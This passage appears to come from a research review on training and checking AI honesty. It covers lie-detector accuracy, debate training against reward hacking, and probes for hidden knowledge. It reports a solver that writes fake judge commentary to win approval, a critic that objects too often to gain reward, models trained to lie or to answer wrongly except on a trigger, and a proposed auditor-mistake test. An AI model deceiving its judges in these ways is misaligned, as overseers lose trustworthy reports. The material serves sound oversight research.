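If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for truthful statements, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has to flag about 63% of truthful statements to catch 90% of lies. That share falls to about 15% at an AUROC of 0.95 and about 2% at 0.99. Except on lies like those in their training data, fine-tuned detectors are therefore far from the accuracy that kept Cundy and Gleave's models honest.

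Asking a large model directly worked better. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, but some of the lies were easy to spot because the transcript included instructions to lie. Models were also better at judging a transcript as a third party than at reporting their own lies, which may mean they can't always identify the reasons for their answers.

Wen and colleagues had also tried a detector, which did hardly better than chance on their own models but worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write unsafe code. The detector may not have failed on the first group, because those models may have made honest mistakes rather than lied.

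### Paying a critic for the truth or for persuasion

Adding a critic can also help a fallible judge. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained to solve math problems, with approval from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

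With only the judge, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution included commentary that the solver had written as if it came from the judge or a critic. This is clearer evidence of misleading a judge than the reading task provides, because here the solver had the whole question and could learn to answer it.

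In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward when the judge approved less of the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

The critic learned to object too often. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, because it earned more reward by getting solutions rejected. The researchers also had to limit the length of its critiques, because without a limit it won almost every debate with long arguments that the judge favored.

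An appendix describes what happened when the critic's reward depended on the truth. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained the critic in two ways:

- In one version, the critic judged the solution itself and earned a reward if its verdict was correct.
- In the other, it earned a reward if it convinced the frozen judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or refuting it.

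In the first version, the critic's reward rose, and the critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, including solutions it hadn't trained on. In the second, the reward also rose, but slowly. The two rewards measure different things, so their values aren't comparable. Still, since the model could learn to classify solutions in the first version, a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the slow progress in the second. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy, or that the judge was too reluctant to change its mind.

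A judge that rarely adopts the critic's verdict can slow the critic's learning. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time without help and adopts the critic's verdict on a random 10% of solutions. If the critic is right 60% of the time, the judge is right on 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69% of solutions. If the critic improves to 90%, the judge reaches 72%. In the second version, a 30-point gain in the critic's accuracy therefore raises its reward by only 3 points.

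*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a related limit in experiments that involved no training. A critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked much less after the critic had spoken.

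A critic could also earn the second reward with a false argument for the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues didn't examine in detail what these critics wrote, so the slow curve doesn't show whether the critic was learning to explain the truth or to push the judge toward it by other means.

### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors for one labeler and not another. The training label was correct if the name "Alice" appeared in the question, and followed a faulty rule if the name was "Bob". For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and thinks the largest city in a region is its capital.

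Most of the models learned both sets of answers, so ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to predict a labeler's mistakes when the question shows whose labels apply. But some rules were hard to learn, including Bob's rule about capitals.

The researchers then tested whether the models still represented the truth while answering as Bob. They trained linear probes on activations from Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. On questions where the two disagree, the probes usually gave Alice's answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

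In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and applied to Bob's hardest. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained and tested on Alice's. It therefore closed about 75% of the gap between those two baselines. Probes on the middle layers did best, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

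The original experiment also included a detector that flagged Bob's questions as unusual, with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were partly detecting the names. They gave each kind of labeler 16 names and tested the detectors on names not used to fit them. Detection got worse on many tasks, and no detector worked well for every model and task. This weakens the claim that unusual activations reveal wrong answers, but it's less of a problem for the truth probes, because the name doesn't indicate which answer is correct.

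In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) ran a newer test on eight models from five families. The models answered multiple-choice questions under instructions to hide what they knew. Dingeto compared the activations at each option and picked the option the model seemed to recognize as correct. This method found the right answer 70 to 87% of the time. On questions the models couldn't answer, it was right 28 to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

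The method also found 85% of the hidden answers in a model trained to answer wrongly unless its prompt contained a trigger. After training designed to remove knowledge, the method's accuracy fell to about its level on unknown questions. Adding the "recognition" signal to a wrong option made one model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random signals of the same size, so the model seems to use this information when it answers.

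A model can therefore learn to give wrong answers while keeping a readable representation of the right ones. But these researchers used a cue or an instruction to produce the wrong answers, and they needed questions with known answers to find or check the signal. Dingeto notes that a model trained specifically to hide what it recognizes can defeat the method. The probes also give developers only a second source to compare with the model's answers, and don't make the model answer truthfully.

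### A decisive test

None of these experiments directly tests whether a reward for justified contradiction teaches truthful answering. A better test would be to train a model on questions where the auditor is right, then give it questions where the auditor is wrong but the researchers know the truth.

Suppose a model sees addition problems labeled with proposed answers, some of which are off by one. An auditing program accepts any label within 0.01% of the correct sum, so it catches these errors only when the sum is below 10,000. It also rejects correct labels that contain a comma, such as "12,345". Training would use only sums below 10,000 without commas, and would give the model extra reward for contradicting labels that the auditor rejects. The test would use larger sums, with and without commas.

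Three things the model might have learned predict different answers:

| Question | Truthful answering | Predicting the auditor | Contradicting by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training:* label right, auditor accepts it | Agree | Agree | Contradict |
| *Training:* label wrong, auditor catches it | Contradict | Contradict | Contradict |
| *Test:* label wrong, auditor misses it | Contradict | Agree | Contradict |
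| *Test:* label right, auditor rejects it | Agree | Contradict | Contradict |

Without the last row, a model that contradicted everything would look truthful.

The model must also be able to work out both the correct answer and what the auditing program would decide. Before training, researchers should check that it can add large numbers without being shown a proposed answer. They should describe the program in the prompt during training and testing, and ask the model separately what the program would decide. If the model can't predict the auditor's mistakes, it can't tailor its answers to them, so its truthful answers don't show that it would still be truthful if it could.

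To isolate the effect of the bonus, researchers would train other copies of the model on the same questions without it. They could then put some of the auditor's mistakes back into training, adding more until the model began to agree with them. This would measure how strong a lean toward truth is, which the SmartVault argument leaves open. Repeating the test on subjects other than arithmetic would show whether the result depends on having such a simple rule.

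Cundy and Gleave's experiment comes closest to the version with mistakes in training. Their models had access to the truth, the detector made systematic errors, and the researchers could check every reply. But their labeler valued an undetected lie twice as much as a truthful reply, so the models had a reason to lie beyond matching the grader. A fairer comparison would start by valuing the two equally, then gradually raise the value of the lie. The experiment also tested only the kind of reply used in training.

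In their harder test, Mallen and colleagues train a probe on easy questions with trusted answers and test it on hard ones where the model's output is wrong, which is nearly the right split. Johnston and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark with a similar split, in which the trusted examples have accurate measurements and the task is to detect false ones. But Mallen and colleagues trained their probe on a finished model, rather than rewarding the model for contradicting wrong labels and then checking what it said.

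Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a fallible judge and problems with known answers, which makes their setup easy to adapt. Researchers adapting it would need to record which problems the solver could already answer, because a wrong solution that the judge accepts may be an honest mistake. They would also need to add a bonus for correcting wrong labels and test the solver on a kind of judge error left out of training.
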